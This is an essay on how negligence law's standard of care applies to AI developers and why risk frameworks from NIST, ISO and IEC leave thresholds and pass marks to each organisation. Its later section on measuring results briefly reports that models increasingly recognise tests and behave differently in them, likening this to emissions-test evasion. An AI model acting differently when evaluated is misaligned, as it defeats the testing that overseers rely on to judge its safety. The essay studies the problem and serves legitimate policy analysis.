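# Standards of Care for AI Developers and What Risk Frameworks Leave Unspecified

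## What a standard of care is and how it differs from a risk framework

The standard of care is the level of precaution that the law requires of people and companies whose activities could hurt others. After an injury, a court measures the defendant's conduct against it. A risk framework is a document from a government or standards body that sets out a process for working out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious it would be, and deciding what to do about it. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have several risk frameworks to choose from, but their standard of care is far less settled. The best-known framework in the United States is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

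Suppose a company follows a risk framework from start to finish while building a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It puts a manager in charge of risk and lists possible harms, with wrong advice about doses near the top. Its engineers write a test of 500 dosing questions and set the pass mark for release at 97 per cent. The model scores 98 per cent, and the company records the remaining errors as an accepted risk. A few months later, one of those errors puts a user in hospital. The user's lawyer argues that the pass mark was too low and that a pharmacist should have checked the answers about dangerous drugs. The framework can't settle either point, because a company could follow it equally well with a pass mark of 90 per cent, or with one of 99.9 per cent and a pharmacist checking those answers.

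In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, the law professor Bryan Choi (2025) identifies examples of this in an older NIST document, the Cybersecurity Framework. Under one item, an organisation should either reduce newly discovered vulnerabilities or document them as accepted risks. The details are in a separate NIST catalogue of security controls, which leaves each organisation to decide what to monitor, how often to monitor it and how quickly to make repairs. Choi concludes that nobody can derive an objective standard of care from such frameworks, because they "do not dictate any particular set of conduct". On this account, a company that adopts one has usually only produced paperwork to justify what it was already doing.

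Other legal scholars, some of whom Choi cites, see the Cybersecurity Framework as a sign that experts broadly agree on the core of a company's duty to protect data. The two views are partly compatible. Experts may well agree that a company should search for vulnerabilities and deal with them, and a company that never searched would have trouble defending itself in court. But they don't agree on how soon a company must act. Choi doubts even the agreement on the basic duty, since there is no clear evidence that organisations that don't use the framework have worse results.

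### Custom, best practice and reasonable care

The standard of care can differ from both industry custom and best practice. Industry custom is what firms in a trade usually do, whether or not it is good enough. Best practice is a method that informed people in the field accept as good, and it may be better than the custom.

Suppose the custom among shops on a street is to mop during opening hours without putting out a warning sign. Best practice, as recommended by professional cleaners, is to mop after closing so that the floor is dry before anyone walks on it. If a customer slips, a court could well decide that a reasonable shopkeeper may mop during the day but has to put out a sign and keep people off the wet part. A shopkeeper who followed the custom would then have fallen short of the standard of care, but taking those two precautions would have been enough to meet it, even though best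 practice asks for much more.

What the court applied there is reasonable care, the ordinary standard of care in negligence: what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances. In an earlier essay, Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes it as a move away from how people usually behave and towards how they should behave. The measure is the same for everyone in a similar position. A newly licensed teenager owes the same care on the road as a racing driver, and an unpaid hobbyist who trains an AI model would have to know the techniques that any prudent modeller knows. Neither the hobbyist nor a paid expert would have to use cutting-edge research that practitioners have yet to take up. (Doctors and lawyers are an exception, since courts measure them against the customs of their own profession.)

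Reasonable care does not depend on a written rule. Law teachers usually trace the idea to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case about a haystack that caught fire by itself and damaged nearby buildings. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) recounts that the owner's neighbours had warned him repeatedly, but he had thought the stack was safe. England had no formal standard for keeping hay, but the court held him liable for departing from what people who kept hay commonly did.

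### The place of the standard of care in a negligence claim

Negligence is the part of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, that deals with carelessness. The injured person has to prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind that the law compensates, typically bodily injury or damage to property. The standard of care is the test for whether the defendant breached the duty. In the chatbot case, the dispute over the 97 per cent pass mark is about breach. Duty would probably be easy to prove, because American courts now define it broadly, and a stay in hospital plainly counts as compensable harm. Causation might be harder, since the company could argue that a pharmacist would have missed the error too.

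### One hazard under three kinds of standard

Engineers and regulators use the word "standard" in another sense, for a written and agreed way of making, doing or measuring something. Only some of these standards give a court or an inspector a definite criterion to apply. Rules about ladders that break under a person's weight illustrate the difference.

In a prescriptive standard, the rule-maker specifies what must be done. For example, *Construction of Wooden Ladders for Underground Use*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires mine ladders to be made of lumber as strong as a named grade of Douglas fir, with side rails at least 2 by 4 inches in nominal cross-section and steps without knots. An inspector can check compliance with a tape measure and some knowledge of timber, and the builder doesn't have to calculate how much weight the ladder will bear.

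A performance standard sets a measurable result and leaves the method open. For example, *Ladders*, a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule for building sites, requires most portable ladders to hold at least four times their maximum intended load without failing, so a ladder meant for 250 pounds has to hold 1,000. In the rule's test for ladders that lean against a wall, the tester sets the ladder at 75½ degrees from the horizontal and applies the load straight down. The manufacturer can use any material as long as the ladder passes.

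A management standard requires people to plan, document and review their work, but leaves the method and result open. British employers have duties of this kind under *The Work at Height Regulations 2005*. They must plan and supervise the work, choose equipment with dimensions appropriate to the "foreseeable loadings", inspect it at suitable intervals if it is likely to deteriorate dangerously, and record what they find. Under Schedule 6, an employer may use a ladder only after a risk assessment has shown that better equipment is not justified, because the risk is low and either the job is short or the site has features that the employer cannot alter. None of these duties specifies a load. An inspector can easily establish that the employer made an assessment, but whether the ladder was strong enough is a matter of judgement, like the pass mark for the chatbot.

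Most documents combine more than one type of requirement. OSHA's ladder rule also fixes the distance between rungs at 10 to 14 inches, which is prescriptive, and requires periodic inspection by a competent person, which is closer to management. The British regulations set a minimum height of 950 millimetres for new guard-rails on construction sites. The White House budget office, OMB (2016), directs federal agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, but acknowledges that one standard may contain both performance and prescriptive elements. A single requirement can also be hard to classify. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), quoted by the Mercatus Center, a court observed that a rule that drivers must be able to see in the dark differs little from a rule that cars must have lights. Readers therefore have to go through a document clause by clause to know how much it settles.

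Whether a standard is binding and how specific it is are separate questions. OSHA's fact sheet on ladders that builders make on site, *Reducing Falls in Construction*, gives dimensions for the side rails that are as exact as anything in the California code, but they come from voluntary guidelines. The fact sheet also includes a duty to train workers, which is compulsory but much less specific. Making a risk framework compulsory would not by itself give it a pass mark.

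Regulators can, however, back a management standard with checks on the product. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort regulation by whether government intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when the results come out. One of their examples of intervention in planning is the US system for meat and poultry plants. Each plant must identify the points in its process where it can control contamination, choose its own limit for each point and keep records. Government inspectors review the plan and the records and may take samples themselves, and a plant that ships contaminated meat has broken the rules even if its plan looked good. NIST's frameworks are voluntary management standards with no such check on the product, and NIST is not a regulator.

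Negligence also fits this scheme. In a later grid, Coglianese places general duties and liability alongside the prescriptive, performance and management types. General duties and liability require people to avoid the ultimate harm but let them choose how. The duty to take reasonable care therefore specifies precautions in no more detail than a management standard does. But a court must still decide whether the duty was breached in the case before it, even if no one has written down which precautions the duty required.

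### From accidents to written standards

For older technologies, much of that detail came from accidents. Hurwitz and Lu describe a sequence in which injuries and lawsuits expose weaknesses in a design, the industry responds by writing down better practices, and courts come to treat those practices as part of reasonable care.

The first example is American railways. In the mid-nineteenth century, courts judged railway accidents without any formal code. Over time, industry associations, including the Master Car Builders' Association, developed technical standards for couplers, brakes and signalling. Congress passed the first Safety Appliance Act in 1893, and by the early twentieth century the standards had become part of federal regulation. Courts then treated them as a minimum, counting compliance in a railway's favour and departures against it.

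Car safety followed a similar course but met more resistance. Manufacturers argued that seat belts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, while lawyers for injured people replied that the technology was available. In a 1966 case against General Motors, a federal appeals court was still hearing the argument that a car's design need not account for injuries in a collision. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that year, and courts later treated the federal safety standards as the baseline for reasonable design.

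Hurwitz and Lu say that standards generally acquire legal importance late, but they call this an intuition that future work could test. One of their examples shows that the process need not take decades. Doctors began using X-rays for diagnosis in 1895, and American courts were admitting X-ray pictures as evidence by 1897. Surgeons soon had reason to take them in difficult cases, if only to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the practice became standard.

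With AI, the documents have come first. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published a standard for AI management systems and guidance on AI risk management, and NIST released its framework. All of these concern how an organisation runs itself. None is comparable to a railway coupler specification, which engineers could write because years of accidents had shown them what a coupler had to do. Hurwitz and Lu consider this "standards-first" approach historically unusual and point out that AI still has no uniform set of performance measures and no mature body of insurers or certifiers.

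Engineering practice for AI could still settle faster than it did for railways. In the 2024 essay, Choi gives two reasons for optimism: commercial developers build their systems with rather similar methods, and there are few of them because the skills and resources needed to compete are scarce. But long efforts to define "reasonable" development practice for ordinary software have produced rival camps and little evidence that any one approach is safer than the others.

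### Who needs the answer

Several people have to decide whether a developer's precautions were adequate, at different times and for different purposes.

- A judge or jury faces it after an injury. They have to decide whether the developer did enough, and for that they need to know which further precautions a reasonable developer would have taken.
- A regulator can act before anyone is hurt. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket, though nobody can sue that driver for negligence. To issue the equivalent of a ticket to an AI developer, the regulator needs a line that the developer could have known in advance.
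- An auditor compares a developer's conduct with a set of criteria. If the only criteria come from a risk framework, the auditor of the chatbot company can confirm that it chose a pass mark and met it, and can say very little about whether 97 per cent was a sensible choice.
- An insurer would use the answer to set premiums, to decide which precautions to make a condition of cover, and to turn some developers away.
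- A developer needs it earliest, before release, when the engineers have a score of 98 per cent in front of them and somebody has to decide whether to pay for the pharmacist.

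## How to find what a risk framework leaves open

All of these people can begin by putting the same five questions to each clause of a framework.

1. Who must act? Some clauses name a post or a team. Others mention only "the organisation", so it may be nobody's job in particular.
2. What must they do? Repairing a fault is one task, and writing a plan for repairing faults is another.
3. How does anyone measure it? A full answer includes the test, the conditions and the size of the sample.
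4. What value is enough? This is usually a number, but any line with a right and a wrong side will do.
5. What follows from failure? It could be a fine, a lost certificate, a delayed release or nothing at all.

OSHA's rule for ladders on building sites settles all five questions. The employer must provide ladders that are strong enough, the rule specifies both the test and the load they must hold, and OSHA can fine an employer whose ladders are too weak.

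When a clause in an AI framework leaves a question unanswered, the reader should find out who is supposed to answer it. The clause may refer to a second document, and the reader has to check that document, and any others it refers to, before concluding that a number is missing. Sometimes a law supplies the answer. Very often the organisation using the framework does, and words like "appropriate", "acceptable" and "organization-defined" are a good sign of that. For example, Choi quotes a NIST document on secure software that tells developers to follow all secure coding practices that are "appropriate" to their languages and environment "to meet the organization's requirements". The organisation writes those requirements and judges what is appropriate, so the clause is less strict than the word "all" makes it look.

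### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The first framework to test is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress ordered in a 2020 law. NIST wrote it for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

The first part defines risk as the likelihood of an event combined with the severity of its consequences. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it works accurately and dependably, is safe, withstands attacks and faults, protects privacy, treats people fairly, produces outputs people can understand, and lets people find out how it was built and who is accountable for it. The second part sets out four functions, and the company with the medicines chatbot did some work under each.

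- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organisation. The company put a manager in charge of risk.
- Map means working out how people will use the system and what could go wrong. The company's list of possible harms belongs here.
- Measure means assessing those risks, with numbers or in other ways. The company wrote its 500 dosing questions.
- Manage means deciding what to do about the risks. The company accepted the errors that remained.

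NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, many of which describe an outcome the organisation should achieve. Under the subcategory Govern 1.3, for instance, the organisation has processes for determining how much risk management it needs, "based on the organization's risk tolerance". The five questions have only partial answers here. No particular person has to act. The task is to have a process, but the clause gives no way to measure the process's quality. What counts as enough depends on the organisation's own risk tolerance, and failure has no consequence because the framework is voluntary.

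Much therefore depends on risk tolerance, which is how much risk an organisation will bear to achieve its objectives. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". It says organisations should first look for limits in existing laws, sector rules and professional requirements, and where they find none, they "should define reasonable risk tolerance". This is circular for a court, because a judge who consults the framework to learn what a reasonable developer would have done finds that the developer should have set a reasonable limit. NIST also concedes that, until people work out how to specify tolerances for AI, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" in some settings.

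The organisation also sets its own metrics and pass marks. NIST (2023) advises using human judgement to choose both the metrics for trustworthiness and "the precise threshold values for those metrics". The seven characteristics can also conflict. For example, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate when data are sparse. Analysis can measure such a trade-off, but NIST says the choice depends on the values that matter in the particular context, and adds only that the organisation should choose transparently and be able to justify the result.

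Organisations don't have to use the whole framework either. They may select the subcategories that suit their needs and resources, and NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". If a developer tells a court that it "followed the AI RMF", the court still has to ask which subcategories the developer selected and what limits it set under them.

Some of the advice is more definite, and a lawyer or an auditor can use it. NIST says accuracy figures should always come with clearly defined, realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. Suppose the chatbot company copied its 500 questions from a pharmacy exam, while its users mostly type half-finished sentences about a child with a fever. Its score of 98 per cent would fall short of NIST's advice, whatever the pass mark. NIST also says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most thorough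 risk management, so the company could hardly justify giving wrong doses the same attention as clumsy wording. And NIST calls it a best practice to separate the people who verify and validate a model from those who build and use it, which an auditor can check against a staff list.

### Revisions and profiles

NIST is revising the framework but has not yet published a new version. The agency's web page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, mentions the revision in one line, and a notice above the online copy of its *Executive Summary* (2023) gives slightly more detail. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Those deletions would change which risks the framework mentions but would not set a pass mark for any of them.

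More detail comes from profiles, which apply the framework to one technology or setting. NIST has a preliminary draft of a profile on AI and cybersecurity, and it plans another for critical infrastructure. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for the infrastructure profile, promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps" and intend to cover needs such as fail-safe operation. The note has no thresholds so far. If the profile eventually includes some, they could matter even though the profile is voluntary, because operators are supposed to use it to tell their suppliers what they require. NIST has also started to draft guidance on particular kinds of test, including NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that NIST is adopting for AI under an executive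 order of September 2026.)

The profile most relevant to developers is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually called the Generative AI Profile. It lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confabulation, in which a model confidently presents false content, and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST suggests numbered actions under many of the framework's subcategories and leaves each organisation to decide which apply to it.

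Action GV-1.3-002 comes close to a rule for releasing a model. It recommends that organisations set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance criteria and review them as part of the "go/no-go" decision on deployment. NIST assigns this work to whoever handles governance and oversight. The clause is firmer than Govern 1.3 because a developer that releases a model without any threshold has clearly not followed it. But the developer still chooses the criteria and the numbers, so 90 per cent would satisfy the clause just as the chatbot company's 97 per cent would.

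The clause also leaves open how accuracy is measured, which can matter as much as the pass mark. If a model scores 98 per cent on 500 questions, and those questions are a random sample of what users ask, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 96.4 to 98.9 per cent. Its true accuracy may therefore be below the pass mark even though its score is above it. A stricter company could require the bottom of the interval to be above 97 per cent, and would then need the same score on about 1,200 questions. Both companies would have a minimum threshold, as NIST suggests.

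Under another action, GV-1.3-007, the organisation should devise a plan to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". Strictly, this covers only devising the plan, so a developer could write one and never use it. A neighbouring action gives some examples of unacceptable risk, such as severe harms that are already occurring. The 2023 framework itself advises developers to stop safely in such cases until they can manage the risk. But it isn't clear whether the company should stop offering the chatbot after one user has gone to hospital. The company could say that one accident in a million conversations is no reason to withdraw a useful product. The user's lawyer could reply that the next overdose may be fatal. Neither can point to a number or rate of accidents at which the company should have stopped.

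Some clauses in the profile are less open. Under GV-1.4-001, organisations should have policies and mechanisms to prevent their systems from generating child sexual abuse material, intimate images of people who have not consented, or content that violates the law. The law defines much of this forbidden output, so the clause mainly leaves open how reliably the mechanisms have to work.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894

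The two documents that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2023 have different functions. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures that an organisation uses to direct its work on AI. An organisation can hire an outside body to audit it against those requirements and receives a certificate if it passes.

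ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance on managing AI risk, so organisations cannot be certified against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general risk management standard that NIST also uses for some of its definitions. The clause on risk criteria in ISO/IEC 23894 is typical. It recommends that the organisation decide how much risk, and what kinds, it is willing to take in view of its objectives. In terms of the five questions, the organisation is the one that should act, and its task is to set a limit. The organisation chooses both the measure and the value, and the clause sets no consequence if it never does so.

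ISO/IEC 42001 goes further. To be certified, an organisation must have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess its risks, consider how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, carry out internal audits and have top management review the results. An annex adds a list of controls. One requires the organisation to define and document how it checks that a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its purpose (validation), and to specify criteria for using these checks. The organisation can leave out a control only if it records a justification.

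Failing to meet the verification control has consequences. If the organisation has no documented checks and no good reason for leaving them out, the auditor will record a nonconformity, and a serious one can prevent the organisation from getting a certificate or make it lose the one it has. But the control is no more specific than NIST's documents about what to measure or what value to reach, so the organisation picks the tests and the pass marks.

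Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, issue certificates after reading the organisation's documents, interviewing its staff and looking at a sample of its records. A certificate attests that the management system met the requirements within a stated scope and that the organisation was using it. It normally runs for three years, with shorter audits in between.

If the chatbot company had a certificate, the auditor could have independently confirmed that the company had considered the effects of wrong answers on patients, set a criterion of 97 per cent, run the test and obtained the right signature before release. But the auditor would not normally have rerun the 500 questions on the model or decided whether a pharmacist should check the answers about dangerous drugs, because the certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of its product. Anyone relying on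 a certificate should also read its scope, which may cover only one division of the company, and check whether the model was released after the last audit.

### One cybersecurity clause and two firms

Choi's cybersecurity example is easier to work through because the missing detail is just a number of days. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is, in practice, a manual for self-assessment. An organisation describes its current protection (its Current Profile) and the protection it hopes to have later (its Target Profile). It draws on five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover) and may include or exclude any item under them.

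The item on repairing new vulnerabilities or accepting the risk is RS.MI-3, under the respond function. Choi takes it from version 1.1, from 2018, which NIST replaced in 2024. It refers to three controls in NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and Choi quotes the words that leave the details open:

- The organisation should continuously monitor "organization-defined metrics" at "organization-defined frequencies".
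- It should review and update its risk assessment at an "organization-defined frequency".
- It should repair genuine vulnerabilities within "organization-defined response times", in line with its own assessment of risk.

Two hypothetical firms keep similar customer records on the same software. Firm A scans its systems every week, updates its risk assessment every three months and gives itself 15 days to repair a flaw. Firm B scans once a month and updates its assessment once a year. It thinks criminals have little interest in its records, so it gives itself 180 days to repair one.

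Both firms discover the same flaw on 1 March. Firm A repairs it on 14 March, while Firm B schedules the repair for August. On 1 June, an attacker tries to exploit the flaw at both firms and gets into Firm B's records.

Firm B can show that it conformed to all three controls. It followed its own decisions about what to monitor and how often. Its risk assessment was up to date by its own schedule. When the attacker got in, 92 of the 180 days it had allowed itself had passed. Under RS.MI-3, its position on 1 June is as good as Firm A's.

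If Firm A had repaired the flaw on 20 March, it would have taken 19 days and missed its own deadline. An auditor would then have to record a failure against Firm A and none against Firm B, although Firm A was months faster. A firm that worries about how its records will look in court therefore has a reason to set long deadlines. Firm B could also have documented the flaw as an accepted risk and never repaired it.

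This is why Choi claims that such frameworks cannot set an objective standard of care. Each firm applies its own measure under RS.MI-3, so a careful firm and a careless one can both conform. The framework's four tiers of readiness, from "partial" to "adaptive", don't set a standard either. Firms in higher tiers have more formal procedures, but Choi points out that two firms in the same tier need not be comparable and that the tier numbers don't correspond to the likelihood of a break-in. NIST resists the idea that anyone can be "compliant" with the framework.

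Choi applies the claim to the AI framework too, and the clauses on risk tolerance and thresholds support him. He calls wrong answers "vanishingly rare," so there may still be a few. For example, a firm that put RS.MI-3 in its Target Profile, found a flaw and then neither repaired it nor recorded anything would have missed its target under any interpretation. A court could use that as evidence against the firm. It could also find that 180 days was unreasonably slow, but it would need evidence from outside the framework, such as how quickly similar firms make repairs.

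### The case for flexible frameworks

NIST leaves the numbers out on purpose, so that organisations of all sizes and in all sectors can use the same AI framework. An accuracy threshold that suits a chatbot about medicines would be far too strict for one that suggests film titles, and a small charity can't run the tests that a frontier developer can. NIST makes a similar case for the Cybersecurity Framework, which lets an organisation spend its money where it will do the most good. Businesses like that flexibility. Choi cites a letter in which the US Chamber of Commerce reports broad support for the framework.

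A shared vocabulary is also useful, even if it is the most that these frameworks offer, as Choi says. If a developer and the hospital that buys its model both use "risk tolerance" in NIST's sense, the hospital can ask for the developer's figure and compare it with its own. The vocabulary also helps after an accident. A lawyer who knows that the company was supposed to record the risks it accepted can ask who accepted this one, when, and on what evidence.

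Another argument for a loose framework is that it attracts many organisations, and NIST can tighten the requirements once they have joined and find it hard to leave. Choi finds this theory attractive in many respects but objects that participation is "an empty prize" without criteria for exclusion. When NIST revised the Cybersecurity Framework, it did not add objective metrics that participants had to meet. The AI framework is younger, and NIST has said it wants to develop benchmarks, testing methods, quantitative metrics and auditing tools for it. Choi thinks those tools could bring real standardisation if NIST completes them.

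Flexibility is a good reason not to set one number for everybody, but a weaker reason to set no numbers at all, because a profile could set a value for a narrow group, such as chatbots that advise patients on doses. Until someone does, the AI frameworks from NIST, ISO and IEC divide the work roughly as follows.

| Subject | What the frameworks provide | What the organisation has to settle |
|---|---|---|
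| Roles | A requirement or recommendation to assign responsibility for risk; in NIST's case, advice to separate testers from builders | Who can stop a release |
| Documents | Risk assessments, test records and, under ISO/IEC 42001, impact assessments and reasons for omitting controls | How thorough each document should be |
| Vocabulary | Shared definitions of terms such as risk and risk tolerance | What "reasonable", "appropriate" and "unacceptable" mean in a given case |
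| Risk categories | NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and 12 risks of generative AI | Which ones apply, and which should give way in a conflict |
| Risk tolerance | A requirement or recommendation to set limits on risk | How much risk is acceptable |
| Minimum tests | A requirement or recommendation to define tests and criteria; in NIST's case, advice to make test sets realistic | Which tests to run, on how many cases, with what pass mark |
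| Stopping conditions | NIST's examples of unacceptable risk and its advice to have a plan for halting | What event or measurement triggers the halt |
| Evidence of effectiveness | NIST's stated intention to evaluate its framework in future | Whether following the framework makes accidents less likely |

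## Why the frameworks do not name specific practices

NIST used to write much more specific standards for computers than it does now. The change has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Experts may not agree on good practice. There may be no way to measure whether a practice reduces harm. The technology may change faster than anyone can write standards for it. Agencies may be avoiding specific rules to protect innovation, or companies may have pressed for loose terms. The remedy depends on the explanation. If companies have talked agencies out of specific rules, a more independent agency could write them, but if nobody knows which practices work, a new agency would have the same problem as NIST.

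### NIST's attempt to standardise software

In the Brooks Act of 1965, Congress told NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, to recommend uniform standards for the federal government's data-processing equipment. Choi traces what followed, largely from the agency's own reports. NIST issued only 27 Federal Information Processing Standards in the first decade, mostly on simple matters such as punch cards, magnetic tape and codes for states and counties. A new standard took about three years if NIST wrote it alone and five if it worked with an industry group. From 1976 to 1986, NIST issued 97 more, on subjects ranging from storage media to encryption and programming languages.

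The standards for data formats and codes worked well, and the standard for COBOL, a programming language for business, began well too. NIST adopted COBOL as the first federal standard language in 1972, when a COBOL program that ran on one manufacturer's computer might not run on another's because their compilers (the tools that translate code into machine instructions) were inconsistent. NIST tested compilers against the standard, and by 1977 more than 61 per cent of federal computer installations in the country used COBOL.

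But NIST expected COBOL to dominate for years and did not approve another language until 1980. It then added FORTRAN, from the late 1950s, and BASIC, from 1963, and told agencies to use only approved languages. Programmers often ignored the rule. Companies such as Microsoft and Apple were using more capable languages, and their products offered agencies more features for less money. NIST dropped the restriction by the mid-1980s.

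NIST's most ambitious project was to standardise the whole life cycle of software, from planning to maintenance. In 1976 it issued detailed guidelines on the documents that programmers should write at each stage. At a workshop six years later, NIST admitted that many software users had never heard of the guidelines, and most of the comments were that following them produced nothing useful. A 1983 guideline recommended a full testing plan before anyone wrote code, but left the plan's contents to depend on the project's needs, schedule and budget. Projects that tried to plan everything first tended to run late and over budget. In a 1980 guide for programmers, NIST had already asked, "How do you know when you have tested enough?" It had no clear answer, except that the amount of testing should depend on what an error would cost.

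Encryption standards were much more successful. NIST's Data Encryption Standard of 1977 became the most widely used encryption method in the world and lasted until 1998, when faster computers had made it obsolete. NIST chose its successor through an open competition and published it in 2001, and that standard also succeeded. An encryption algorithm does one job, so mathematicians can compare the strength and speed of competing algorithms, and NIST can test whether a product uses the chosen one correctly. Even so, one encryption standard from the 1990s, the Clipper Chip, failed because people did not trust it. It gave the government a way to decrypt messages, and public comments ran 318 to 2 against it.

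In 1988, Congress gave NIST its present name and a new job, helping companies bring technology to market. NIST also had to cooperate with private organisations on voluntary consensus standards, which companies and other interested parties agree among themselves. A 1995 law directed all federal agencies to use such standards. NIST withdrew most of its own processing standards and, by March 2024, had issued only seven since 1995. When the White House asked it for a cybersecurity framework in 2013, NIST had written few software standards for almost two decades.

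### Disagreement among experts

Choi thinks the lack of expert agreement was the main reason for NIST's failure. If he is right, we would expect standards to be specific wherever experts agree, and private organisations to be vague in the same places as NIST. The record fits both predictions. NIST was specific about data formats and encryption. Its framework for secure software cites many private standards, all of which, according to Choi, leave the central decisions to the developer's judgement.

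Software engineers still disagree about which development method is best. Some favor Microsoft's method of secure development. Others believe that safety-critical software needs detailed planning before anyone writes code, and others prefer to work in short cycles because this makes faults easier to correct. Most companies use their own method. All of these methods produce faulty software, and nobody knows their error rates.

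The same seems to be true of AI. *AI Malpractice* (Choi) observes that scholars who want AI developers to owe special duties to the public agree little on what those duties should be. But people who disagree about how to run a whole project may still agree about one step in it. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot how to harm themselves, where a regulation might require the chatbot to give crisis hotline information. Similarly, pharmacists could probably agree on a list of drugs for which the medicines chatbot should always state the maximum daily dose, even if they could not agree on a pass mark for the whole test. Disagreement therefore explains why NIST has no general rule on how much testing is enough, but it is a weaker explanation for the shortage of narrow rules in NIST's profiles.

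### The difficulty of measuring results

Experts might agree sooner if they could see which practices work, but measuring this for rare accidents takes an enormous amount of data. Suppose the medicines chatbot causes one serious accident in every million conversations, and an automatic check on doses would halve the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the company would need about 46 million conversations with the check and 46 million without it. It would expect about 23 accidents in the first group and 46 in the second. Few companies have enough users for this, and those that do would have to withhold a promising precaution from half of them.

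Accident records are an alternative, but they can be hard to interpret. Choi cites a count of security incidents at federal agencies that rose by more than 1,120 per cent between 2006 and 2014, while the agencies were following an older NIST approach to risk. Critics took this as a sign that the approach did not work, but hackers may have attacked more often, or agencies may have become better at noticing attacks. The count also cannot show how many incidents there would have been without that approach.

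The effects of requiring companies to plan for risks are easier to measure in some other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite studies in which foodborne illness fell after food companies had to plan for contamination, and toxic air pollution fell in states that required firms to plan how to prevent it. Researchers could count illnesses and measure emissions, but for AI they would need a reliable count of accidents. Coglianese and Crum suggest building one by requiring reports to a central system.

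In the meantime, developers and governments rely partly on tests before release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several weaknesses in these tests. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, vary widely in quality. They stop distinguishing between models once many score near the top, and the test conditions differ from real use. Another method is red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack a model to find its faults. The results can depend on who is in the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use. Researchers have questioned whether another team would get the same results. A model may still be dangerous even if a team finds nothing, especially when the team had little time or access.

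A more recent problem is that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. This would also undermine the chatbot company's score of 98 per cent. The confidence interval around the score covers luck in the choice of questions, but it is valid only if the model treats test questions like real ones. If the model is more careful whenever a question looks like part of an exam, a test with 5,000 such questions would give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in exams, not of how it behaves in real use.

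### When performance standards fail

Some critics of NIST's approach want performance standards instead. Jim Dempsey, whom Choi cites, has called for cybersecurity rules with outcomes that regulators can measure. Such rules let companies look for the cheapest method and change it when a better one comes along. Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, argues that the case for them is mostly theoretical and that they can work badly, especially when nobody can adequately define, measure or monitor performance.

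Car emissions are his best-known example. Volkswagen evaded a US limit on nitrogen oxides for seven years with cars that ran more cleanly in the official test than on the road. Makers of diesel truck engines had earlier programmed their engines to behave differently in the test. According to the law blog Notice & Comment, the Environmental Protection Agency sued the leading manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million, the agency's largest settlement up to that time. An AI model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it, so a regulator could not rely on the company's honesty to prevent the problem.

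A company can also pass a test honestly and leave the public no safer. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese's summary of his own research, describes an early US rule requiring medicine containers to be hard for children to open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't open the containers either. Some left their aspirin bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning. Regulators took years to add a test with adults. They made a similar mistake with airbags, which at first only had to protect a dummy the size of an average man. Some airbags that passed were dangerous to children and smaller adults.

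The chatbot company could repeat the mistake if a regulator counted only wrong answers. The easiest way to improve the score would be to refuse every difficult question, and some users would then guess the dose. A better standard would also limit unnecessary refusals, and the regulator would have to decide how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for fewer refusals.

These difficulties explain the missing pass marks well. They explain less about the absence of prescriptive rules, because an inspector can check that a chatbot displays a hotline number without measuring how many lives this saves. Whoever writes the rule still needs some reason to believe that displaying the number helps, but that reason can come from experience with hotlines outside AI.

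### Fast-changing and varied technology

Coglianese and Lazer consider the measurement problem alongside how much firms differ and how quickly their technology changes. If a government can measure results cheaply, it can use performance standards. If firms work in similar ways and their technology is stable, the government can tell them what to do. If neither condition holds, there is a strong case for management standards, because the firms know much more than the government about their own risks. This account is more favourable to management standards than Choi's, but it depends on the government being able to make firms plan properly and then carry out their plans.

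Coglianese and Crum argue that AI belongs in the last group. Developers use different data, designs and training methods, and people use the same model to write code, draft letters and do research. A fixed rule can easily fail to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a ban on using race as a variable would not stop a model from discriminating by postcode, and could make the discrimination harder for the developer to detect.

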